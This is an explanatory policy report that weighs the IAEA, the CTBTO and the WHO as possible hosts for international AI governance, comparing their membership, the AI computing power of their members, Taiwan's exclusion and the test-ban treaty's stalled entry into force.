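# The IAEA, the CTBTO and the WHO as hosts for AI governance: membership gaps and political standing

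## The three bodies and what hosting an AI function would involve

Several governments, UN officials and AI companies want an international body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that would assess what the strongest systems can do, set standards for them, or check that states keep to agreed limits. States could found a new organization for this or give the work to one that already has members, staff and a budget. An existing organization that took on an AI function in addition to its own work would be a *host*. Three candidates are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions; and the World Health Organization (WHO).

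With money and time, the IAEA, the CTBTO and the WHO could each hire AI experts. They have far less control over which states belong to them and whether those states act on their findings. The test for each body is therefore whether the states that matter for AI are members, whether its rules bind them, and how much political standing it has with them, meaning how far they accept its findings and decisions as fair and act on them. The states that matter most are the United States and China (the "leading AI powers"), whose firms train most of the strongest models. Other states and territories matter because they make chips, house computing capacity or have strong laboratories.

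### Where the idea came from

The nuclear comparison entered the debate in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would likely need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human-level systems. For any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. They proposed that companies adopt parts of it voluntarily first and that individual countries follow.

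UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea within weeks. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, told reporters on 12 June that the world must take seriously the warnings of AI's own developers. In his answers to their questions, transcribed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he valued as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited", but that only member states could create it. He added that states and international organizations were struggling to compete with the technology platforms on scientific and technical knowledge. By July he had widened the list of models. IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*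 reports that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

The best-known objection came from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that IAEA-style verification would fail for AI. Nuclear weapons require plutonium, highly enriched uranium or other special materials. These materials are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts, so whoever controls the materials controls the weapons. AI is mostly general-purpose software, and open-source models spread freely. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, based on what was known in mid-2023.

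Afina and Lewis partly concede that their argument about materials is weakened by the heavy investment and supercomputers that training can require. OpenAI's leaders hoped to track this bottleneck. The disagreement is over whether computing power is scarce enough, and hard enough to hide, to be monitored as uranium is in nuclear inspections. The objection counts only against verification. Afina and Lewis still wanted an international agency for AI modelled on the IPCC, either as a new body or as an extension of an existing one such as the International Telecommunication Union.

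In 2023 OpenAI's leaders and Guterres had in mind a new agency modelled on the IAEA. Neither proposed that the IAEA itself take on AI. The founders of a new agency can choose its members and voting rules, whereas those of an existing host are already fixed. Interest in existing bodies later grew. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institutional solution had faded, and governments would more often adapt and extend existing institutions' mandates than build new institutions. Calls for an AI agency returned in 2026, again raising the question of where to put it.

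### The three organizations

**The IAEA** grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Its founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature in October 1956, and the agency began work in 1957. The Statute gives it two aims: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. All members vote in the General Conference, which meets yearly, admits new members and approves the budget. The 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency between those meetings and usually decides by simple majority. The General Conference elects 22 of the governors by region. The outgoing Board designates the rest and must choose the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", both worldwide and within regions. This rule gives states with advanced nuclear technology a near-permanent seat, but a state could lead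 the world in AI without qualifying for one.

IAEA members pay on a scale that follows the UN's, which tracks national income. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed to collect about €439 million from 180 states for 2026, some €172 million of it for nuclear verification. In The Korea Times column *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (September 2026), former officials John Carlson and John Tilemann put the combined share of the United States and China at 45% and complained that both increasingly pay late. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it had money for operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) repeated the warning and added that more than half of the members had yet to pay. An AI function funded from the same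 dues would depend on the United States and China, the two states it most needed to examine.

**The CTBTO** does not formally exist yet. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an organization to implement the treaty, but it is not in force. "CTBTO" is the everyday name for the Preparatory Commission, a provisional body in Vienna run by the treaty's signatories. They founded it in November 1996 to build the treaty's monitoring system and promote ratification. A state needs only to sign the treaty to join, and 187 have done so, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

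Each signatory has one seat in the CTBTO's plenary. Under the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), members should decide by consensus. If they cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking consensus, after which matters of substance are decided by a two-thirds majority. Signatories pay on an adjusted UN scale, and any that has not paid in full within 365 days of the bill loses its vote. According to the CTBTO's web page *The Preparatory Commission*, about 80% of the budget goes to verification, and the Commission is independent of the United Nations, though a relationship agreement has linked the two since 2000. Under the founding resolution, the Commission lasts until the treaty's parties have held their first conference, and then hands its functions and assets to the permanent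 organization.

**The WHO** is a specialized agency of the United Nations based in Geneva. Its Constitution, adopted in 1946 and in force since 1948, states its objective as the highest possible level of health for all peoples. The World Health Assembly, in which every member has one vote, sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. A 34-member Executive Board prepares the Assembly's meetings and carries out its decisions. Members pay assessed dues, but most of the WHO's money comes from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations and other donors, who often specify how it may be spent. In certain fields, the Assembly can also adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them, or enter reservations, within a set period. This power is rare among international organizations. The International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report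 dangerous outbreaks, were adopted under it.

### Four AI functions

The work that people want done on AI falls into four functions, and they ask very different things of a host.

*Scientific assessment* means a regular, authoritative account of what AI systems can do and what risks they bring. It needs experts and data. The experts can come from anywhere and can keep working if a government stays away. Data is harder to get because private companies develop most of the strongest systems and, as the Carnegie Endowment paper notes, share too little about them. A host without the United States or China as a member would still publish reports, but they would contain less information, and the missing country's government could more easily dismiss them.

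*Standard setting* means agreeing on rules for testing, securing or deploying AI systems. A host needs technical committees, a procedure for settling disagreements, and regulators or firms willing to adopt the standards. It does not necessarily need the power to impose them. The IAEA's Statute, for example, authorizes it to set nuclear safety standards, but these apply only to the agency's own operations, projects it assists, and other nuclear activities for which a state requests them. The danger for AI is that a large power outside the host organization could write a rival standard.

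*Incident notification* means that states report serious AI accidents or near-misses so that others can protect themselves. The host needs a contact point that is open around the clock, a definition of what counts as an incident, and members willing to report embarrassing events. The WHO and the IAEA both have experience with this. The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing the event. In 1986, after Chernobyl, states also agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, with the IAEA as its clearing house. If a state does not take part, other states have no right to be told what goes wrong on its territory.

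*Verification of agreed limits* is by far the most demanding function. If states promised, say, not to train models above a certain size, checking would require access to data centres, chips or training records in the countries that train the strongest models. The IAEA has the most experience of such work. According to the Korea Times column, it has some 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for the agency's own projects and arrangements in which the parties have requested inspection. For everything else, inspectors rely on a safeguards agreement, a state's separate agreement with the IAEA that lets them check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The CTBTO also negotiates country by country. Of the 89 states that host its monitoring facilities,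 50 have signed an agreement on them, and 42 of those agreements are in force. Membership alone has never given inspectors access in either organization, and there is no reason to expect that it would for AI. If either leading AI power refused access, a limit on the strongest models would go unchecked in one of the two countries where it mattered most.

Some AI functions would also require a change to the host's founding text. The IAEA's Statute confines the agency to atomic energy, so a broad AI mandate would probably need an amendment. That takes a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members (120 of 180). It would then apply to all members, and a member that disliked it could leave.

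### Signature, ratification and entry into force

All three organizations rest on treaties, and a state accepts a treaty in stages. *Signature* shows that the government means to join, but as a rule it does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty. *Ratification* is the final consent to be bound. The state completes whatever its constitution requires (in the United States, a two-thirds vote in the Senate) and deposits a document with the government or official who keeps the treaty's records. *Entry into force* is when the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it.

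Each treaty sets its own threshold for entry into force. The IAEA Statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. No single government could block it, and it took effect in under a year. The CTBT requires all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 to ratify.

### How a body can lack a state

A *membership gap* exists when an AI power is outside a body, or is a member but not bound by the body's rules. These gaps have several causes and do different kinds of damage.

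The simplest case is a state that never joined. It owes the body no dues, data or access. It may still cooperate when that suits it, but nobody can require it to.

Membership counts also do not show how far states are bound, because a state can join a body without accepting all its obligations. The CTBTO is the clearest example. A state that signs the treaty gets a seat and a vote and must contribute to the budget, but the obligations, including on-site inspections, do not apply until the treaty enters into force. The IAEA and the WHO have milder versions of this gap. An IAEA member can sit on the Board without having opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors, and a WHO member can reject a health regulation that its neighbours follow.

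Some states later take back their consent. Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023 but kept its signature, so it remains a member of the Preparatory Commission. Other states leave altogether, as the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Leaving can be easy. An IAEA member only has to give written notice, though it still owes that year's dues. A departure is more disruptive than an absence the organization had planned for from the start, because the organization loses money and cooperation it was counting on.

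Finally, a state may remain a member, pay its dues and be legally bound, yet still reject what the body decides. This is a failure of political standing, which membership lists don't show. The usual charge is *politicization*, meaning that a technical body's findings or decisions serve its members' political aims. The charge matters most when the IAEA's Board makes a non-compliance finding, a decision that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board can then call on the state to remedy the breach. It can also cut off the agency's assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights as a member. Only the Security Council can impose stronger measures, and the United States and China can each veto them.

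## Which AI powers belong to the IAEA, the CTBTO and the WHO

The table below covers thirteen AI powers. The years in the IAEA column come from the agency's *List of Member States* (November 2024). The CTBT dates come from *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), a list by the US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. That list predates Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023. The WHO column gives the year each government accepted the WHO's Constitution. "Not signed" and "not ratified" describe the position in 2026.

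| AI power | IAEA member | CTBT signed and ratified | WHO member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; not ratified | No (accepted 1948, left January 2026) |
| China | Yes (1984) | Signed 1996; not ratified | Yes (1946; Beijing has held the seat since 1972) |
| Taiwan | No (lost China's seat in 1971) | Not signed | No (lost China's seat in 1972; observer 2009–2016) |
| United Kingdom | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; ratified 1998 | Yes (1946) |
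| France | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; ratified 1998 | Yes (1948) |
| Germany | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; ratified 1998 | Yes (1951) |
| Japan | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; ratified 1997 | Yes (1951) |
| South Korea | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; ratified 1999 | Yes (1949) |
| India | Yes (1957) | Not signed | Yes (1948) |
| Israel | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; not ratified | Yes (1949) |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes (1976) | Signed 1996; ratified 2000 | Yes (1972) |
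| Saudi Arabia | Yes (1962) | Not signed | Yes (1947) |
| Russia | Yes (1957) | Signed 1996; ratified 2000; withdrew ratification 2023 | Yes (1948) |

Every government in the table except Taiwan belongs to the IAEA, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. India and Israel are members although neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members differ in how much they open to inspectors. Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France, which the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. India and Israel accept safeguards at particular sites. The United States and China have therefore never been under full IAEA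 inspection, even for nuclear material.

Ten of the thirteen have signed the CTBT and so have a seat in the CTBTO. India, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan have not. Only six of the ten have a ratification that still stands, and the United States and China are not among them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts both among eight Annex 2 states that have never ratified. Russia, which withdrew its ratification, is a ninth holdout. Security concerns and domestic politics hold these states back, in a mix that differs for each. The treaty is not in force, so it does not yet bind the six either. Several of the holdouts still help pay for the monitoring system. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, recorded the United States, China, Russia and Israel as fully paid up at the end of 2023.

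Twelve of the thirteen AI powers belonged to the WHO until January 2026, when the United States left over the handling of COVID-19 and the size of its dues. China is still a member.

### Taiwan

Taiwan belongs to none of the three, yet the AI industry depends heavily on it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single foundry on the island makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind AI models. The foundry, TSMC, makes them to designs by Nvidia and other firms.

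Taiwan's exclusion goes back to a dispute over who represents China. After 1949, both the People's Republic in Beijing and the Republic of China, which had retreated to Taiwan, claimed to do so. Taipei at first held China's seat at the United Nations, the IAEA and the WHO. In October 1971, the UN General Assembly's Resolution 2758 recognized Beijing's representatives as the only lawful ones and expelled Taipei's. The IAEA's Board of Governors followed in December and the World Health Assembly in May 1972, although Beijing did not take up IAEA membership until 1984. Taiwan could not join the CTBT when it opened for signature in 1996, because the treaty is open to "all States" and the UN Secretary-General, who keeps its records, follows the General Assembly on which governments qualify.

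Resolution 2758 never mentions Taiwan. Beijing maintains that it established that Taiwan is part of China, while Taipei and Washington answer that it decided only who represents China. The legal dispute makes little practical difference, because only about a dozen governments recognize Taipei and it could not win a vote on admission. The IAEA and the CTBTO admit only states. The WHO also admits, as associate members, territories that do not conduct their own foreign relations, but the government responsible for them must apply on their behalf. For Taiwan, that would mean an application from Beijing, which Taipei would never accept. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined on that basis in 2002.

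Nuclear inspections in Taiwan continued all the same. Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970, and the IAEA had two agreements covering the island. One was a 1969 agreement with Taipei. The other also included the United States, Taiwan's main nuclear supplier, and took effect only days before the Board gave China's seat to Beijing. The Board let safeguards continue on the understanding that the agency's relations with the authorities in Taipei would be non-governmental. The IAEA still inspects the island, which it calls "Taiwan, China", and reports on it each year. It also applies the wider access measures that many states accept through an additional protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement.

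The IAEA can inspect states that are not members. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021) lists Andorra as a non-member with a safeguards agreement from 2010 and an additional protocol from 2011. Antigua and Barbuda had an agreement in 1996 but joined the IAEA only in 2015. Taiwan's case is unusual because the agency works with authorities that most of its members do not recognize as a government.

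A scheme to verify limits on AI training might include reports from Taiwan's chip makers on how many advanced chips they ship and to whom. The nuclear precedent suggests that Taiwan could take part without being a member of the host organization, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The agreements already existed in 1971, so the Board only had to let them continue. An AI arrangement would start from nothing, with China already a member of the host. Beijing also had good reason to want inspectors in Taiwan, since they made a Taiwanese bomb less likely. Records of chip sales, however, could help Washington enforce its export controls against China. Beijing might still accept them if they also showed what American companies were buying, but that would require a bargain that the nuclear case did not. Finally, the United States had leverage over Taiwan as its patron, and American pressure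 in 1977 and again in 1988 ended Taiwanese research that could have led to a weapon.

The WHO's arrangement for Taiwan proved far more fragile. From 2009 to 2016 Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei", on a yearly invitation from the Director-General. Beijing did not object while Taiwan's president was Ma Ying-jeou, who favoured closer ties with the mainland. His successor, Tsai Ing-wen, took office in May 2016 and would not endorse Beijing's formula that both sides belong to one China. The invitations stopped in 2017. Taiwan's allies have since asked the Assembly to take up the question, without success. A yearly invitation that depends on Beijing not objecting is a poor basis for any AI function that needs Taiwan's cooperation over many years.

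Taiwan has also had a contact point for exchanging outbreak reports with the WHO since 2009, which is closer to what AI incident notification would need. The contact point's value is disputed. On 31 December 2019, Taiwanese health officials emailed the WHO to ask about pneumonia cases in Wuhan and mentioned that patients were in isolation. Taipei later called the email a warning that the WHO had ignored. The WHO replied that the email requested information and did not mention person-to-person spread.

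### Weighing members by computing power

The IAEA and the CTBTO look close to universal by number of states, and both are still growing. The IAEA had 172 members in September 2020, according to IAEA's *The Members of the Agency* (2020), and 180 four years later, after Samoa, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Tonga, Cabo Verde, Guinea, The Gambia, the Cook Islands and Somalia joined. These states may add to the IAEA's nuclear work, but they don't bring it closer to the companies that train frontier models. The contrast is starker for the CTBT, which had 157 ratifications in the State Department's list of 2012 and has 178 in NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. Over the same period, the number of Annex 2 states that had ratified fell from 36 to 35 because Russia withdrew its ratification.

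Computing power is a better weight for AI, since training and running the strongest models takes vast numbers of specialized chips. The research organization Epoch AI has published two series of computing power by country. The older one appeared in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered 500 systems and put about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The database, later renamed *GPU Clusters*, captured only 10–20% of global capacity, according to Epoch AI, which has since retired it.

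The newer series uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where chips went. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that this is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips are shipped from Taiwan, where they go through packaging, the last main step of manufacture. The best public estimate of the location of the world's AI chips therefore relies on records of trade from Taiwan, the one AI power that none of the three bodies admits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

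That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The upper limit for each body's total is 100% minus the shares of the AI powers outside it. ABP Live, a Hindi-language news site, puts India's share at 1.6% but gives no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. Where the calculation below lacks a figure for a power outside the body, the body's true total is somewhat under the limit.

| Group of states | Subtract from 100% | Upper limit |
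|---|---|---|
| IAEA members | Taiwan | Just under 100% |
| CTBTO members (signatories) | India (1.6), Saudi Arabia, Taiwan | 98% |
| States with a standing CTBT ratification | United States (72), China (10), India (1.6), Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan | 16% |
| WHO members before January 2026 | Taiwan | Just under 100% |
| WHO members since January 2026 | United States (72), Taiwan | 28% |

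The IAEA and the CTBTO also have a lower limit of 82%, because the United States and China belong to both. The WHO's lower limit is now 10%, which is China's share alone. These lower limits assume that every chip outside the United States and China is in a non-member state, which is false, so the real figures should be much closer to the upper limits.

A body can include most of the world's countries while its members hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power. About 95% of the CTBT's signatories have ratified it, but together they have at most 16% of that power. They include large economies such as Germany, Japan and France, which once led in supercomputing but now play marginal roles in AI, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the older series. When the United States left the WHO, the organization lost one of its 194 members and almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing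 power.

### How far to trust the figures

The American share is the more reliable of the two main numbers, since both of Epoch AI's series put it between 72% and 75% despite using quite different methods. Using the older shares would lower the upper limit for the WHO today from 28% to 25%, and the limit for the CTBT's ratifiers to below 10%. The American share is also rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the new series, puts it at 60–63% of each year's new supply from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. On that last figure, the WHO's remaining members received at most 22% of the new supply.

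China's share is much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's earlier data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) had been smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Using the low or high estimate instead, with everything else unchanged, would shrink China's total by about a fifth or increase it by nearly half. A 10% share would then range from roughly 8% to 15%.

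Legal sales could push it higher. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* cites licensing data showing that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though not all of them necessarily arrived. The IAEA's coverage would not change, because China and the countries through which smuggled chips are likely to pass are all members. But the upper limit for the CTBT's ratifiers could fall from 16% to about 12%.

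A deeper problem with sorting chips by country is that the government where a data centre stands may have little hold over the company using it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its computing power, and a third of what is fit for training the most advanced models, from data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. A count by location assigns these chips to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, both of which have ratified the CTBT, while the laboratory training the model answers to Beijing. An inspector would need the host country's permission to enter the building and probably the Chinese company's cooperation to learn what was running inside. Such renting may decline, because since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access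 to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power.

American companies also operate abroad, and on a far larger scale. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting what they owned in all countries. Ownership is an imperfect guide too, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But the figure means that some of the 28% of computing power still in WHO member states belongs to companies subject to the law of the United States, which has left the WHO.

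The calculation leaves out chip-making. If the IAEA, the CTBTO and the WHO were ranked by how many of the most advanced chips are made in their member states, all three would score close to zero, because Taiwan is in none of them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and show that a country's place in it depends heavily on whether one counts companies' headquarters or their factories. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one is in Switzerland. For Vietnam the figures are one and four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control.

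How much these omissions matter depends on the AI function. For incident notification, a country's computing power is a weak guide to whether its absence matters, because an AI system can cause an accident wherever people use it. Computing power is a much better guide for verification, and a limit on only the largest training runs would concern even fewer places. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with capacity equal to about 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. Three of the top 60 were in China. Inspectors with access to all of these sites could monitor the most likely locations for a giant training run, but most of the world's AI chips would be elsewhere.

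## Why the test ban treaty is not in force and what its organization can do meanwhile

The United States and China both have a vote in the CTBTO and host its monitoring stations, but the test ban treaty binds neither of them. The treaty has 179 ratifications but is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. The obstacle is Article XIV, its rule on entry into force, which negotiators settled only in the last weeks of the talks in 1996.

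### Article XIV and the list of 44

Under Article XIV, as printed in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. This requirement does not relax with time. States that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up the remaining ratifications, and they have done so 14 times since 1999. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a paper from a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty, acknowledges that these meetings have become a formality. The ratifiers cannot amend Article XIV either, because the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force.

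The list consists of the states that, in 1996, both took part in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and appeared in the IAEA's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. This gave countries such as Peru and Bangladesh, which nobody expected to test a bomb, the same power to hold up the treaty as the United States. Bangladesh told the Conference that, as one of the world's poorest nations, it would have to base its decision on "budgetary arithmetic".

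The long list was a way to cover eight states without naming them. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the talks by a disarmament research group, Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted every country able to test a nuclear weapon to join before the ban took full effect. The countries able to test were the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Governments giving up tests did not want their rivals to remain free to test. When Britain proposed a formula that covered only these eight, India, China and Israel complained that it singled them out, and a list based on reactors looked more neutral.

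By June 1996 the United States, France and most other delegations wanted a more flexible rule, so that no listed country could block the treaty. Russia, China and Britain refused any provision for waiving the list, and Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, gave in to them. Britain, Russia, China, Pakistan and Egypt had all insisted on including every nuclear-capable state. Of these five, only Britain has a ratification in place today. The other four are among the nine states that now keep the treaty out of force.

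India fought the rule hardest. Its prime minister had proposed a test ban in 1954, but in 1996 India wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to a timetable for disarmament and to stop them improving their weapons. One draft based the list on the countries that would host monitoring stations and laboratories, and India responded by withdrawing the facilities it had offered. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not accept any wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. The final text used the reactor tables, from which India could not withdraw. Ramaker correctly assured India that Article XIV obliged nobody to ratify, but under that article the treaty could not enter into force for any state unless India ratified it.

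The Conference on Disarmament adopts texts only by consensus, so India could block the treaty there on its own. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without agreement, and Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. This bypassed India's veto over adoption, but the text still gave India a veto over entry into force.

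### The nine missing states

Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. In October 1999 the Senate rejected ratification by 51 votes to 48, which left supporters 19 short of the 67 they needed. The short, highly partisan debate centred on whether the country could keep its warheads reliable without test explosions, since the programme for doing so was unproven, and whether the half-built monitoring network would detect cheating. The Arms Control Association argues that both doubts are now much weaker. The network is more than 90% complete, and the directors of the American weapons laboratories have concluded that they do not need explosive tests to maintain the arsenal.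 However, the network can still miss very small explosions, so senators still could not be certain that it would detect every violation.

Technical progress has not changed the politics of ratification in the United States. Democratic administrations since 1999 have supported ratification and Republican ones have not. In February 2018 the first Trump administration announced, without giving a reason, that it would not ask the Senate to approve the treaty. The present administration has kept that position. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, which 174 states backed. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, the United States explained that several paragraphs conflicted with American policy or were under review, and that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". This explanation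 does not identify a fault in the treaty.

China has raised no formal objection either. Its government says that it supports the treaty and that ratification is a matter for the legislature, the National People's Congress, which has had the text since about 2000 without voting on it. Outside analysts commonly think that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. Another plausible explanation is that China wants to keep the option of testing. It has carried out 45 nuclear tests to the United States' 1,030, so it has less test data, and a binding ban would make that difference permanent. American ratification would probably lead China to ratify if it is only waiting, but might not if it wants to keep the option of testing.

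Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification in 2023. Egypt ties its decision on ratifying to Israel's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel worries that hostile governments could request inspections in bad faith, and it wants equal standing in the treaty's Middle East and South Asia group, where Iran objects to Israel's presence.

India conducted a series of nuclear tests in May 1998 and then declared a moratorium. That September, according to the Arms Control Association, its prime minister assured the UN that India did not intend to be one of the last holdouts, but it has still not signed the treaty. Pakistan tested weeks after India and has since promised not to be the first in the region to resume testing, but it has not signed either. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017 and is the only country known to have tested this century.

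Several of these governments are waiting for one another to ratify. If the United States ratified, it would remove Russia's stated reason for withdrawing its ratification and put pressure on China. If China then ratified, India would find it harder to stay out. Even then, North Korea alone could keep the treaty out of force.

Tonga signed the treaty and, on 7 July 2026, became the 179th state to ratify it. In *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), the CTBTO celebrates ratification by every Pacific island state. But Tonga is not one of the 44 Annex 2 states, all of which must ratify before the treaty can enter into force, so the number of Annex 2 ratifications stayed at 35. Of the 196 states that could join, 17 have no ratification in place, and nine of those are in Annex 2. The other eight could all ratify without bringing the treaty any closer to taking effect.

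A reporter for the Russian newspaper Kommersant put this objection to Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, in Chernenko's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. Floyd answered that each signature is a commitment to the treaty's aims, that another state was close to ratifying, and that almost every country had promised not to test. His answer supports the treaty's moral weight but doesn't explain how the treaty could enter into force.

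### What the organization can do now

The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day it enters into force, so the signatories had a reason to start building at once, and the Preparatory Commission has been building the system ever since. The commission's first meeting, in November 1996, broke down over the organization's structure, its budget and which countries' nationals would get the senior posts. Signatories agreed in March 1997 on $28 million for the first nine months, although some questioned the hurry when entry into force looked so distant.

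The finished network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. By July 2026, the organization had certified that 307 of these 337 facilities met its technical requirements. Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low sounds in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which help show whether an explosion was nuclear. About 2% of the infrasound network existed in 1997, and 54 of its 60 stations were certified by the end of 2025.

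The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes the raw data and the results to the signatories. According to the CTBTO, the communications network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. The data centre leaves it to governments to judge whether a state has conducted a nuclear test.

The network was designed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. It can now detect a 500-tonne explosion, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. Floyd points out in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that it picked up all six North Korean tests, including the smallest. The readings also have civilian uses. Twenty-two states have signed agreements to use them for tsunami warnings, and the network registered the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the Beirut port explosion in 2020.

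This work costs about $140 million a year, according to the Peace and Health Blog, and employs more than 300 people. During the 1996 talks, Japan warned that it would not pay for the Commission if the treaty took unreasonably long to enter into force. Three decades later, Japan was still giving extra money for research on detecting radioactive gases.

Still, the organization's finances are tightening. Signatories have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, just as the first generation of equipment wears out. In 2025 the organization had completed or was working on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment. Voluntary contributions are becoming more important. Countries that host the smaller "auxiliary" seismic stations must pay for their upkeep, and several developing countries have struggled to do so. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped.

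### What has to wait for entry into force

The monitoring network is one of four parts of the treaty's verification system. The others are a procedure for questioning a state about a suspicious event, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures such as sharing information about large chemical explosions that sensors might mistake for nuclear ones. Floyd told Chernenko that these matter most below 500 tonnes, because the treaty bans explosions of any size and the sensors will never detect those with yields close to zero.

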